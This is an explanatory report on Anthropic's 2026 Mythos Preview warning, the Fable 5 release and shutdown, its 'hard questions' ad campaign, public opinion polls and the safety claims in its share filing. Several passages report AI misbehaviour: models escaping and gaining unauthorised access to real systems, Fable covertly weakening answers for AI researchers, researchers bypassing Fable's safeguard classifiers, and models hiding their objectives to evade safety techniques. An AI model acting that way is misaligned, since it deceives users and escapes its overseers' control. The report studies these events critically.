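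Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

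Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The free use was also a trial for some of the world's largest software buyers, which made it less of a sacrifice, or what the CSET study calls a reducible cost. Participants who used up their credits would pay five times what Anthropic later charged for Claude Opus 4.8. That price suggests that Mythos was expensive to run, so Anthropic might have had to ration it for a while even if it had been harmless.

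### Banks, officials and investors

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting in Washington. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting in a television interview quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He added that the bankers were already in town, which makes the meeting sound less dramatic than the headlines did.

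American officials' concern about Claude Mythos is not independent evidence that it was dangerous, because Anthropic had been discussing the model with them before the announcement. The discussions gave Anthropic influence with a government that had tried to ban its products six weeks earlier. Anthropic later said it had worked closely with several agencies as they developed the approach behind an executive order on AI security, issued on 2 June.

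*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) gave Anthropic's valuation as $380 billion on 9 May. A funding round that month valued the company at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The timing fits the idea that the warning about Mythos raised Anthropic's value, but the company was already growing quickly, and its paying subscribers had more than doubled in the first months of the year, before the announcement. No one has separated the effect of the warning from the effects of that growth or of having a better model.

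### Reasons to doubt the claim

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or published its false-positive rates. A false positive is a reported flaw that does not exist. If only 50 of a tool's 1,000 reported flaws were real, engineers would waste most of their time checking the others, and a claim of "thousands of flaws" would be misleading. Khlaaf also said that withholding the model "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims" and lets Anthropic present this as a public service. Another expert, Ajder, did not think the announcement was "security theatre" and found the claims substantial.

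Anthropic had partly anticipated the problem by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a flaw's details, for many of the unpatched flaws. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had them in April. But the hashes cannot show how many false alarms Mythos raised. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* pointed out that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on only 198 manual reviews. It added that many of the flaws were in older software or were impossible to exploit.

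Other critics thought the warning was marketing. Newport wrote in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that early independent tests suggested Mythos might be little more than Claude Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks. He wanted the public to discount almost everything AI companies claim about their own models. That spring, Altman dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing".

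The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus compared Claude Mythos with GPT-2. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, published in June, he wrote that the Amodeis and Clark had used the same routine for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." He noted that the world had not ended, that Anthropic's valuation had jumped, and that the company was now selling a model it had recently called too dangerous.

A careful company would also follow the sequence Marcus describes, warning people, restricting access while they prepared, and releasing the model once it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic restricted the model to prevent a disaster, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the warning was false. But a company could defend any false alarm this way, so the case that the Mythos warning was justified depends on evidence from people who had used the model or checked the flaws it found.

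### What the outside evidence showed

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos within days of the announcement. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

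The harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment. A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

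These results contradict the suggestion that Mythos was hardly better than Opus 4.6, but they do not show that it could break into every network. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once given access, but said it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against good defences. It also described Mythos as a step up in a field where AI was already improving rapidly.

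In late May, an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) provided much of the information Khlaaf had asked for. Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows the results, from the model's first reports to the repairs.

| Flaws in open-source software by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos, at any level of severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
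| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws disclosed to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, repaired | 75 |

About 9% of the reported flaws that people checked were false alarms, which is low enough for the reports to be useful. But Mythos often rated flaws as more serious than they were. Of the checked findings it had rated high or critical, only 62% were both real and that severe. Independent security firms did most of the checking, though they were working with Anthropic. The blogger Davi Ottenheimer stressed that people had checked only 28% of the findings Mythos rated as serious, and 8% of the total. Anthropic's estimate that the scan would eventually yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws assumes that the unchecked findings are as reliable as the checked ones.

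Anthropic's April claim of thousands of serious flaws therefore went further than the evidence the company had published, but later checks made it believable. The partners also reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and the total does not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. But an engineer had to repair each flaw, so the count is better evidence than a benchmark score.

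Mythos did less well on curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other tools had already searched thoroughly for flaws. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received five reports from Mythos, of which one was a real flaw of low severity, according to AI Productivity. He thought Mythos had performed about as well as the earlier tools. This is only one project, but it is the kind of comparison with existing tools that Khlaaf had said was missing.

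Only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers had been fixed by 22 May, partly because many reports were recent and partly because volunteers could not keep up. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send fewer reports. The slow pace of repairs supports the argument for giving defenders a head start, but it also means that finding flaws faster than people can fix them may itself be dangerous.

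The general warning about AI and hacking gained further support later, when OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped and hacked real organisations. Those models were acting without instructions, whereas Anthropic's main fear about Mythos in April was that criminals or hostile states would use it. The incidents show that models could seriously damage real networks, but not that withholding Mythos prevented an attack.

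### OpenAI's restricted cyber models

One week after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI restricted a model too. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests for security work. OpenAI at first limited it to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a similar version of GPT-5.5 for people who protect critical infrastructure.

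OpenAI had begun its programme for verified security workers in February, so it was not simply copying Anthropic. It also restricted access less than Anthropic did. The general version of GPT-5.5 had been available to the public, with safeguards, since late April, and the restricted version was mainly more willing to help with sensitive work, not more capable. OpenAI wrote that companies should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and planned to verify thousands of individuals using objective criteria, whereas Anthropic had chosen about 50 organisations itself.

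Altman's complaint about fear-based marketing is still awkward, because OpenAI was publicly saying that its own models needed similar controls. Both companies evidently thought the danger was real but disagreed about how many people should have access.

A better objection to Anthropic's decision is that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Security tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Either Anthropic could have released Mythos safely with similar safeguards, or OpenAI was taking a risk that Anthropic had declined to take. Anthropic evidently believed the latter, since it wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos.

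### The public release of Fable 5

Anthropic released a Mythos-class model on 9 June, eighteen days after writing that. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed papers for its share offering just over a week earlier. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

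Fable's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. If a classifier flagged a request as being about hacking or biological weapons, Fable would usually pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tell the user. To reduce the chance of missing a dangerous request, Anthropic set the classifiers so broadly that they also blocked many harmless ones. The company said that at least 95% of sessions still ran entirely on Fable. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which some customers disliked.

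Marcus was therefore only partly right that Mythos was "no longer too dangerous to release". Anthropic had released the model's general abilities but still restricted its full hacking skills, which is roughly what it had said in April it wanted to do. The timing remains suspicious because Anthropic may have been hurrying ahead of the approaching share sale. The company says it doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, which could explain how it progressed so fast but not why it hurried.

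People who tried Fable generally agreed that it was powerful. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* reported that it made competing models "feel small and dumb". Anthropic charged twice as much for it as for Opus 4.8. After two months of publicity about a model described as too dangerous to sell, the company had a slightly safer version to offer customers who had become curious about it.

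### Fable's hidden limits

Within hours of the release, researchers found a paragraph about weakened answers in Fable's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's abilities and risks. If a user asked for help building frontier AI, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. According to the system card, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic might do this by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings.

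Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But those organisations would be the ones doing AI research, so a small lab could have received many weakened answers and drawn false conclusions from them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's reason, which was that it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Hiding the limits would also have made them harder to evade.

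The reaction was furious, even among people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected the main objections. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said this "secret sabotage" greatly "raises the status of the argument that AI safety has been hype" to justify monopoly. Howard, who had been undecided about GPT-2 in 2019, accused Anthropic of sabotaging other people's frontier research while using its best model for its own.

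Anthropic apologised within a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. Fable would now notify users when it passed a request about frontier AI development to a weaker model. Anthropic kept the restriction, which still gave it an advantage. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter of Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, called Anthropic's cautious release of the hacking abilities reasonable but argued that customers should be free to build competing products. It compared the restriction to Microsoft banning Windows users from writing software that competes with Microsoft's.

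The episode damages Anthropic's reputation more than the decision to withhold Mythos. Anthropic had asked customers to trust a model that would sometimes mislead them about the quality of its work, and those misled would have included Anthropic's competitors. However, the company had disclosed the policy voluntarily, and the policy fits its long-standing fear that AI will speed up its own development.

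### When the government believed the warning

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

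Anthropic now had to argue that its model was not very dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the flaws were minor, that other public models could find them, and that Fable's risks were "comparable to the risks of existing models". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could reproduce the one attack Fable had demonstrated.

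This is consistent with Anthropic's April warning, which was about Mythos without Fable's safeguards. But the two models were the same underneath, and Anthropic had spent two months explaining how much harm they could do in the wrong hands. Officials who had taken that seriously had some reason to worry when they heard that the safeguards had a gap. If Anthropic's tests are right, the officials were wrong to assume that any gap would expose the abilities Anthropic had warned about.

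The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. While the controls were in place, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company also promised to give the government early access to future models. Bove observed that the threat of another shutdown could have hurt the planned share offering. The affair is some of the best evidence that a warning can backfire on the company that issues it, although earlier hostility between Anthropic and the administration may also have influenced the order.

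### How a warning can be both true and profitable

Anthropic says Mythos was good at hacking because it was good at programming and reasoning, the abilities most of its customers pay for. An accurate warning about the model therefore also advertised it, whatever Anthropic intended. The charge of criti-hype fails here because the abilities were largely real. Anthropic's financial interest is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it is not evidence that the claim was false.

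The same overlap gives a company a motive to exaggerate details that outsiders cannot check quickly. With Mythos, these were the severity of the flaws, the number that people had confirmed, and the model's lead over its competitors. Anthropic overstated the first two in April, and its lead over OpenAI was small within weeks. It could have avoided much of the criticism by publishing the AI Security Institute's results and an error rate with its announcement.

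Anthropic had a stronger financial motive to exaggerate in 2026 than OpenAI did in 2019, but its warning was much easier to test. OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would be used to produce convincing lies in large numbers, which would be difficult to count and to trace to the model. Anthropic's warning concerned software flaws, which a programmer can confirm without trusting the company that reported them.

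The delay was also more useful for Mythos in 2026 than it had been for GPT-2. Nine months of studying GPT-2 produced an unreliable detector and some experience with releasing models in stages. Restricting access to Mythos for two months led to hundreds of software repairs, which will still protect people who install the updates when a less careful lab releases a similar model.

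## The "hard questions" campaign of July 2026

On 9 July 2026, eight days after Claude Fable 5 went back on sale, Anthropic released a film called "There's hope in hard questions". The film raised doubts about AI in general, whereas Anthropic's Super Bowl films had mocked a competitor's plans. The campaign around it is the fullest example so far of the own-the-harm strategy. It also revived an argument about whether AI companies turn people against AI by warning them about it.

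### The film

Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions* credits the film to Mother, the agency that made the Super Bowl films, with Myles McAuliffe as director. It lasts 90 seconds and consists mostly of still photographs. STALKR's *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026), by the picture researchers who found many of the photographs, describes a mixture of everyday snapshots, photojournalism and "outright provocative imagery". The voices belong to people Anthropic had interviewed.

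The film opens with a sharp piano note and a burning house. A voice asks, "Can AI be trusted?" while software scans the faces in a crowd. Another asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" and hundreds of headstones appear for a moment. Early shots also show a person asleep on a street and workers in what looks like a mine. Other speakers wonder how to make sure AI benefits most people, and what work would mean if AI took almost all the jobs.

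About halfway through, the speakers turn to their hopes. They ask whether AI could help people feel less misunderstood, or make someone a better teacher and mother. One thinks it might cure things that nobody is close to understanding. Another asks, "What if we started to be more human again?" The film ends with the slogan "Keep thinking", from Anthropic's 2025 campaign.

Nobody in the film answers the questions or mentions anything Claude can do. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Dark New AI Ad Rattles Viewers Online* noted that the film dwells on larger questions and doesn't promote the company's models directly. The film promotes Anthropic's character instead. Unlike the promise to keep advertisements out of Claude, it contains no claim that a customer can check.

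### Where the company takes responsibility

The own-the-harm strategy has four steps. The film itself takes only the first, naming the harms, and members of the public do the naming. Anthropic accepted responsibility in its written announcement and claimed special competence on the campaign's website. It did not mention its rivals, but a company that makes a show of facing hard questions implies that others avoid them.

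Someone who saw the film only on television therefore saw the harms and a brand name, but not Anthropic's reasons for thinking it could prevent those harms. This is risky because leaving an objection unanswered tends to make a message about a public issue less persuasive.

The questions are also about AI in general, which makes them easier for Anthropic to ask. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an X user who thought the real question was "can Anthropic be trusted?" Three weeks after the film came out, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It changed some of its security practices and planned an independent review with METR. In that report, Anthropic admitted harm by its own models, which it had not done in the film.

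### The website and the surveys

The campaign's website has portraits and recordings of people Anthropic met while travelling around the United States. One of them, Kamille, is a substitute teacher and tattoo artist whose chronic illness took six years to identify. She wants to know whether AI will help doctors diagnose patients faster. Visitors can also send in their own questions. According to TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'*, the subjects include misuse, children, lost jobs and the resources data centres need, so Anthropic did not limit the campaign to flattering subjects.

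Anthropic could also draw on two large surveys. In June, it published the first results of its Public Record, a survey of the American public (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews with Claude users.

| | Public Record | Interviews with Claude users |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November and December 2025 | One week in December 2025 |
| People | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, from YouGov's online panel | 80,508 volunteers with Claude accounts, in 159 countries |
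| Method | Questionnaire with set lists of hopes and harms | Conversation with a version of Claude, which also sorted the answers |
| Most common hope | Curing diseases (48% put it in their top three) | Doing better work (19%) |
| Most common worry | Losing jobs to AI (64%) | Unreliable answers (27%) |
| Worried about jobs | 64% | 22% (jobs and the economy) |

Only the Public Record is a good guide to the general public's views, because Anthropic weighted its sample to match the US population. Everyone in the interviews already used Claude and had agreed to talk to it about AI. The difference on jobs also comes partly from the method. People in the Public Record went through a list of 20 harms, and anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" about a harm counted as worried. Interviewees had to describe their worries in their own words, and many who would have ticked "job loss" on a list may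 have talked about something else.

Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. Publishing this was candid, but the figure covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show whether people trust Anthropic more or less than its rivals.

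The public had also suggested answers to the film's question about who would hit the brakes. About 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% put making companies legally liable for harm among their top three choices, and 44% chose putting safety before growth. The film mentions none of these findings. In its post about the survey, Anthropic did point to its policy framework, which would let governments block or recall dangerous AI, but the draft bill it was showing to Congress by September put strict conditions on that power.

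### The promise to report back

In exchange for the public's questions, Anthropic promised to "publicly track and report the specific actions" it was taking and to be clear about where it might fall short. In *Mother's new Anthropic ad*, Hall (2026) joked that the agency might have set itself up for the longest-running campaign in history.

At launch, the website had a link labelled "See our progress so far". By early December, Anthropic did not seem to have published a later report going through the public's questions and grading its response, although it may have put some of this material elsewhere. Its security incident disclosures and Risk Reports cover some of the same subjects, but it did not write them as answers to the campaign.

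Anthropic set no date for a report and no measure of success in the announcement, so it could publish nothing for a year without clearly breaking its promise. A schedule would have been a stronger signal of commitment, because everyone could have seen a missed deadline.

### Mockery, anger and praise

The film ran widely during the football World Cup, including the quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. On 13 July Sam Altman wrote on X that he had thought it was satire. *Найновіша реклама Anthropic лякає людей* (Сизов, 2026), a report on a Ukrainian news site, adds that he joked that he kept checking whether the post came from an account with a misspelt version of Claude's name. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and Anthropic had mocked his company before the Super Bowl, so his opinion is weak evidence of how other people saw the film.

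The cemetery caused the most anger. It appeared to be Arlington, where the United States buries many of its war dead. Some critics were appalled to see those graves shown with the question about hitting the brakes. Another post, quoted by Landymore, mocked the idea of raising the danger of superintelligence by showing "300 American gravestones for half a second".

Rob Bensinger, who takes the risk of extinction from AI very seriously and has written about it for years, objected to using that risk to improve a company's image. Anthropic could answer that football fans are unlikely to read a 20,000-word essay by its chief executive, and that a commercial may be the only way to reach them. But the film doesn't explain how AI might kill anyone or what a viewer could do about it, so it is not much use as public education.

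Jeff Beer, a critic at Fast Company Middle East, thought the film itself was not the main problem. People were angry about layoffs and data centres, he argued, and no commercial could change that. He also said AI brands look trivial if their advertisements are fun and insincere if they are serious. He preferred the investor Mark Cuban's suggestion that AI companies tour the towns likely to lose jobs and offer help, because it was too late to explain the benefits of AI.

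Other viewers liked the film. TechRadar found YouTube comments calling it "profoundly beautiful" and "thought-provoking", and others calling it "dystopian marketing slop". Hall called it "pretty captivating" and gave it 8 on her site's creative scale. STALKR, which had worked on the film, reported that it came first in AdAge's list of the top five campaigns.

Creative Moment's *Anthropic asks the hard questions, but has it built your trust?* praised the film but pointed out that humility is often a way to sell. It compared the film with KFC's advertisement apologising for running out of chicken in Britain, and with Volkswagen's "Think Small", which presented the Beetle's size as an advantage. In both advertisements the company admitted a weakness of its own, whereas Anthropic's film raised questions about AI in general, which are less likely to win sympathy.

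Investors may have been a more important audience than viewers at home. Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck comments on Anthropic's new ad* (2026) reproduces an Inc. headline suggesting that investors might see a pitch for the coming share sale. This is plausible because Anthropic had confidentially filed its papers the month before. But the World Cup would be an expensive and roundabout way to reach investors, whom the company could address directly.

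### What viewers thought

Posts on X are unlikely to represent everyone who saw the film. Most viewers post nothing, those who do tend to have strong feelings, and a good joke is shared more widely than mild approval. Many of the critics seemed to work in technology. YouTube commenters are also unrepresentative, and quite a few of them were there to ask for more access to Fable.

Market researchers can measure a commercial's effect better by showing it to a representative group or asking viewers what they remember. No such test of "There's hope in hard questions" seems to be public. MarketCast's *The Brands That Cracked World Cup Advertising Effectiveness* (2026) lists the 15 English-language advertisements that stood out most during the final. None is from Anthropic, but the list doesn't show whether the film ran during the final or whether MarketCast tested it.

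MarketCast's general advice was unfavourable to films like this one. Football has few commercial breaks, and the company concluded that demanding advertisements are the most likely to lose viewers. iSpot had earlier tested one of Claude's 2025 commercials on Americans aged 16 to 49, who thought it was mainly about its visual presentation. If the new film had the same effect, many viewers would have remembered the headstones and forgotten the hopeful half, but this is an untested guess.

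### Amodei's warnings about jobs

The question about losing almost all jobs echoed a warning Dario Amodei had been giving for more than a year. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

When Amodei warned about job loss, he was predicting harm from his own company's success. Unlike the warnings about extinction or biological weapons, this one describes what would happen if Claude worked as intended and sold widely. It is also the warning closest to what people already fear, since job loss was the most common worry in every state in the Public Record. Americans were more worried about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue".

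The warning can also work as an advertisement, because an employer who hears that AI could do half of junior office work may see a way to cut the wage bill. But in the same interview, Amodei suggested that governments could take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue to help the people who lost out. At Anthropic's October 2025 revenue rate of $7 billion a year, that would be $210 million a year. Someone trying only to sell software would have little reason to propose a tax on it, but no government was about to adopt the tax, so proposing it cost him nothing.

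Events have also given people reasons to worry about jobs. Fast Company Middle East cited a report that employers gave AI as the reason for 43% of American job cuts in May 2026. Some employers may have blamed AI to avoid admitting that business was bad, but a worker who is told that AI replaced him can become anxious without hearing from Amodei.

### The argument over doom

Several people blamed the industry's unpopularity that summer on its pessimism. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 6,500-word essay that it was "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, read this as a likely jab at Amodei. Wilkins thought a cheerful essay wouldn't help either, because executives were treating anger about data centres and unwanted AI content as a messaging problem.

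Gioino, writing in Fortune, made the fullest case that the warnings backfire. She thinks people come to associate a company with whatever it keeps talking about, so she recommends following the airlines, which leave danger out of their advertising. She also cites the linguist George Lakoff's observation that telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. A lab that keeps saying "safety" therefore reminds people that AI, including its own, might be unsafe.

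According to Gioino, engineers, safety researchers, investors and business customers take Amodei's concern as a sign of diligence, but they would have trusted him anyway. The general public, she says, sees a burning house and concludes that all AI companies, including Anthropic, are bringing about a dystopia. This would explain how Anthropic could grow so fast even though the public disliked its industry. Its money comes mainly from businesses, so public anger is more likely to stop it getting permission for a data centre than to drive away a large customer.

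Lakoff's point that telling people not to think about something makes them think about it applies better to the airlines than to Amodei. An airline that says "don't worry about crashing" defeats its own purpose by mentioning the crash. Amodei wants people to think about the danger, because he is asking for laws and slower development. A warning that makes voters more worried achieves part of what he says he wants, even if it also makes them like his company less.

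In August, Amodei replied on X, in a post Willison quoted, that the causes of this distrust went back decades and that a cheerful campaign would not fix it. He thought the claim that AI will cure cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive.

He thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies, including Anthropic, had not yet delivered on their big promises. "That is totally on us," he wrote. This is a more direct admission than anything in the film, because it concerns his own company's failure. It is also hard to reconcile with the film's second half, which had offered the hope of cures a month earlier.

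Amodei and Wilkins agree that messages can't repair the industry's reputation, although Wilkins mocked AI executives as a group for believing the opposite. Amodei expects cures and other benefits to win people over, but Wilkins thinks AI is making life worse for most people while a few companies profit, and a new drug would not stop a data centre from harming the people who live near it.

### What the polls show

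The polls that Gioino cites from 2026 leave no doubt that many Americans distrust AI:

- Gallup found that nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, a sharp rise in one year. Trust in how businesses use AI fell after rising for two years.
- Most people in Pew's survey thought AI was advancing too fast. Only a small minority expected its effect over the next two decades to be positive overall.
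- More than three-quarters of the people Quinnipiac polled trusted AI only rarely or sometimes.

The wording of each question matters. Someone who trusts a chatbot "sometimes" may be sensible, since chatbots are sometimes wrong, so combining that answer with "rarely" makes the public look more hostile than it may be. Amodei has called for a slower pace and would presumably join the majority in Pew's poll, so that result could show that people dislike AI companies or that they have accepted what some AI companies told them. None of the three questions is about whether people trust a company more or less when it admits a danger.

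Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in August 2023 and was 50% in June 2025.

Altman's testimony and the extinction statement both came in May 2023, so the jump seems to fit Gioino's argument, but ChatGPT also spread around the world in those months, and millions of people saw for themselves what it could do. Concern had not risen in Pew's 2025 survey, which took place about two weeks after Amodei's first big warning about jobs. That counts slightly against the idea that his warnings drive opinion, though many respondents had probably never heard of him.

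Neither side's explanation fully fits Gallup's figures. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose for two years while executives kept giving warnings, which is hard to explain if the warnings steadily reduced trust. Amodei's explanation, that distrust goes back decades, can account for low trust but not for why young adults turned against AI so sharply in a single year. Something newer must have contributed, and possible causes include layoffs, data centres, AI in schools and the warnings themselves.

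The Public Record gives Amodei's theory some support. Americans rated AI companies only a few points below their federal, state and local governments, as one would expect if they distrusted powerful institutions in general. Among people who used AI every day at work, 54% were worried about losing jobs to it, compared with 70% of people who never used it. That fits the idea that benefits win people over, but people who already liked AI may have been more willing to use it.

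The same difficulty arises with education. In the same survey, fear of losing jobs to AI was almost 10 points more common among Americans with postgraduate degrees than among those with no education beyond high school. Perhaps the postgraduates read more news and had come across more of Amodei's warnings, or perhaps they were worried because AI is better at their kind of work, as Anthropic believes. A one-time survey that doesn't record what people have heard can't distinguish between these explanations.

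Even if warnings reduce trust, they may explain little of the national figure. Suppose one in five Americans remembers hearing an AI executive warn about the technology, and the warning lowered trust among those people by 5 percentage points. National trust would fall by only 1 point. Warnings could be the main cause of the distrust only if far more people noticed them or the effect on each person was very large.

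Researchers could measure the effect directly by showing the film to a random half of a group and an unrelated commercial to the other half, then asking everyone how much they trust AI, Anthropic and its competitors. They would need about 2,000 people in each half to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in trust from 15% to 12%. Hoes and Gilardi used a similar design with news headlines but did not ask about trust in the companies. Anthropic plans to repeat its Public Record regularly and could add this test using less than a tenth as many people as it surveyed the first time.

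## Safety claims in Anthropic's share offering

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The company had to describe itself in the document, and investors could sue over that description. Anthropic's July film had contained no claim that a viewer could check. The company's shares began trading on 19 November.

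### What changes in a securities filing

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration document contained an important false statement or left out an important fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Damages depend mainly on how far the shares have fallen below the offering price. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the base offering at 980 million shares at $83 each. If the shares fell $10 below that price, Anthropic could owe up to $9.8 billion unless it could show that something other than the false statement or omission had caused the fall.

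The threat of investor lawsuits is greater for precise safety claims than for vague ones. Courts usually treat a statement such as "we are committed to safety" as too vague for an investor to rely on, whereas "we test every model before release" is either true or false. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to keep the vague claims and delete the precise ones, even though the precise ones would tell the public more.

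Warnings are much safer for Anthropic, because if a danger comes true, the company can answer a lawsuit by pointing to the page that mentioned it. Investors expect a long list of risks, so an insincere company would include one as readily as a sincere one. The main exception to this legal protection is that courts have let investors sue when a company described something as a mere possibility after it had already happened. An admission about what a model has done is therefore more informative than a prediction of what AI might do.

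Securities law also restricts what a company says outside the filing. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, it cited a rule that lets companies disclose little more than their plan to offer shares, and it did not give a price or number of shares. Companies can still run ordinary advertising to customers during this period, so the film could run during the World Cup.

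### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compared Anthropic's 69,800-word list of risks with those in other technology offerings, including Meta's, which ran to 15,600 words. The warning about risks to humanity attracted most of the attention, and Anthropic acknowledged that people "within our organization" shared the concern.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. If a model behaved badly in that work, it could introduce flaws into the training of later models, and Anthropic might not notice.

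Anthropic also admitted that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives or behaviour. It said that its ability to measure whether the models were doing what people intended "may decline as a result". This admission was about Anthropic's own product, unlike the film's questions, and it undercuts the company's claim to special competence. The company also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

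In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic had played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it understated how much it would give up for safety. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, which is much more alarming than saying that AI "could" pose such a risk.

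A sincere leader should describe the danger the same way to every audience, so the milder language counts somewhat against Anthropic. But lawyers write these documents to survive lawsuits, and nobody can properly defend a figure of 10–25% in court. Omitting the warning would also have been awkward. The State of AI pointed out, before the filing became public, that if Anthropic underplayed the risk, its head of alignment science would be on record contradicting it. Anthropic may have included the warning partly because its staff had left it little choice.

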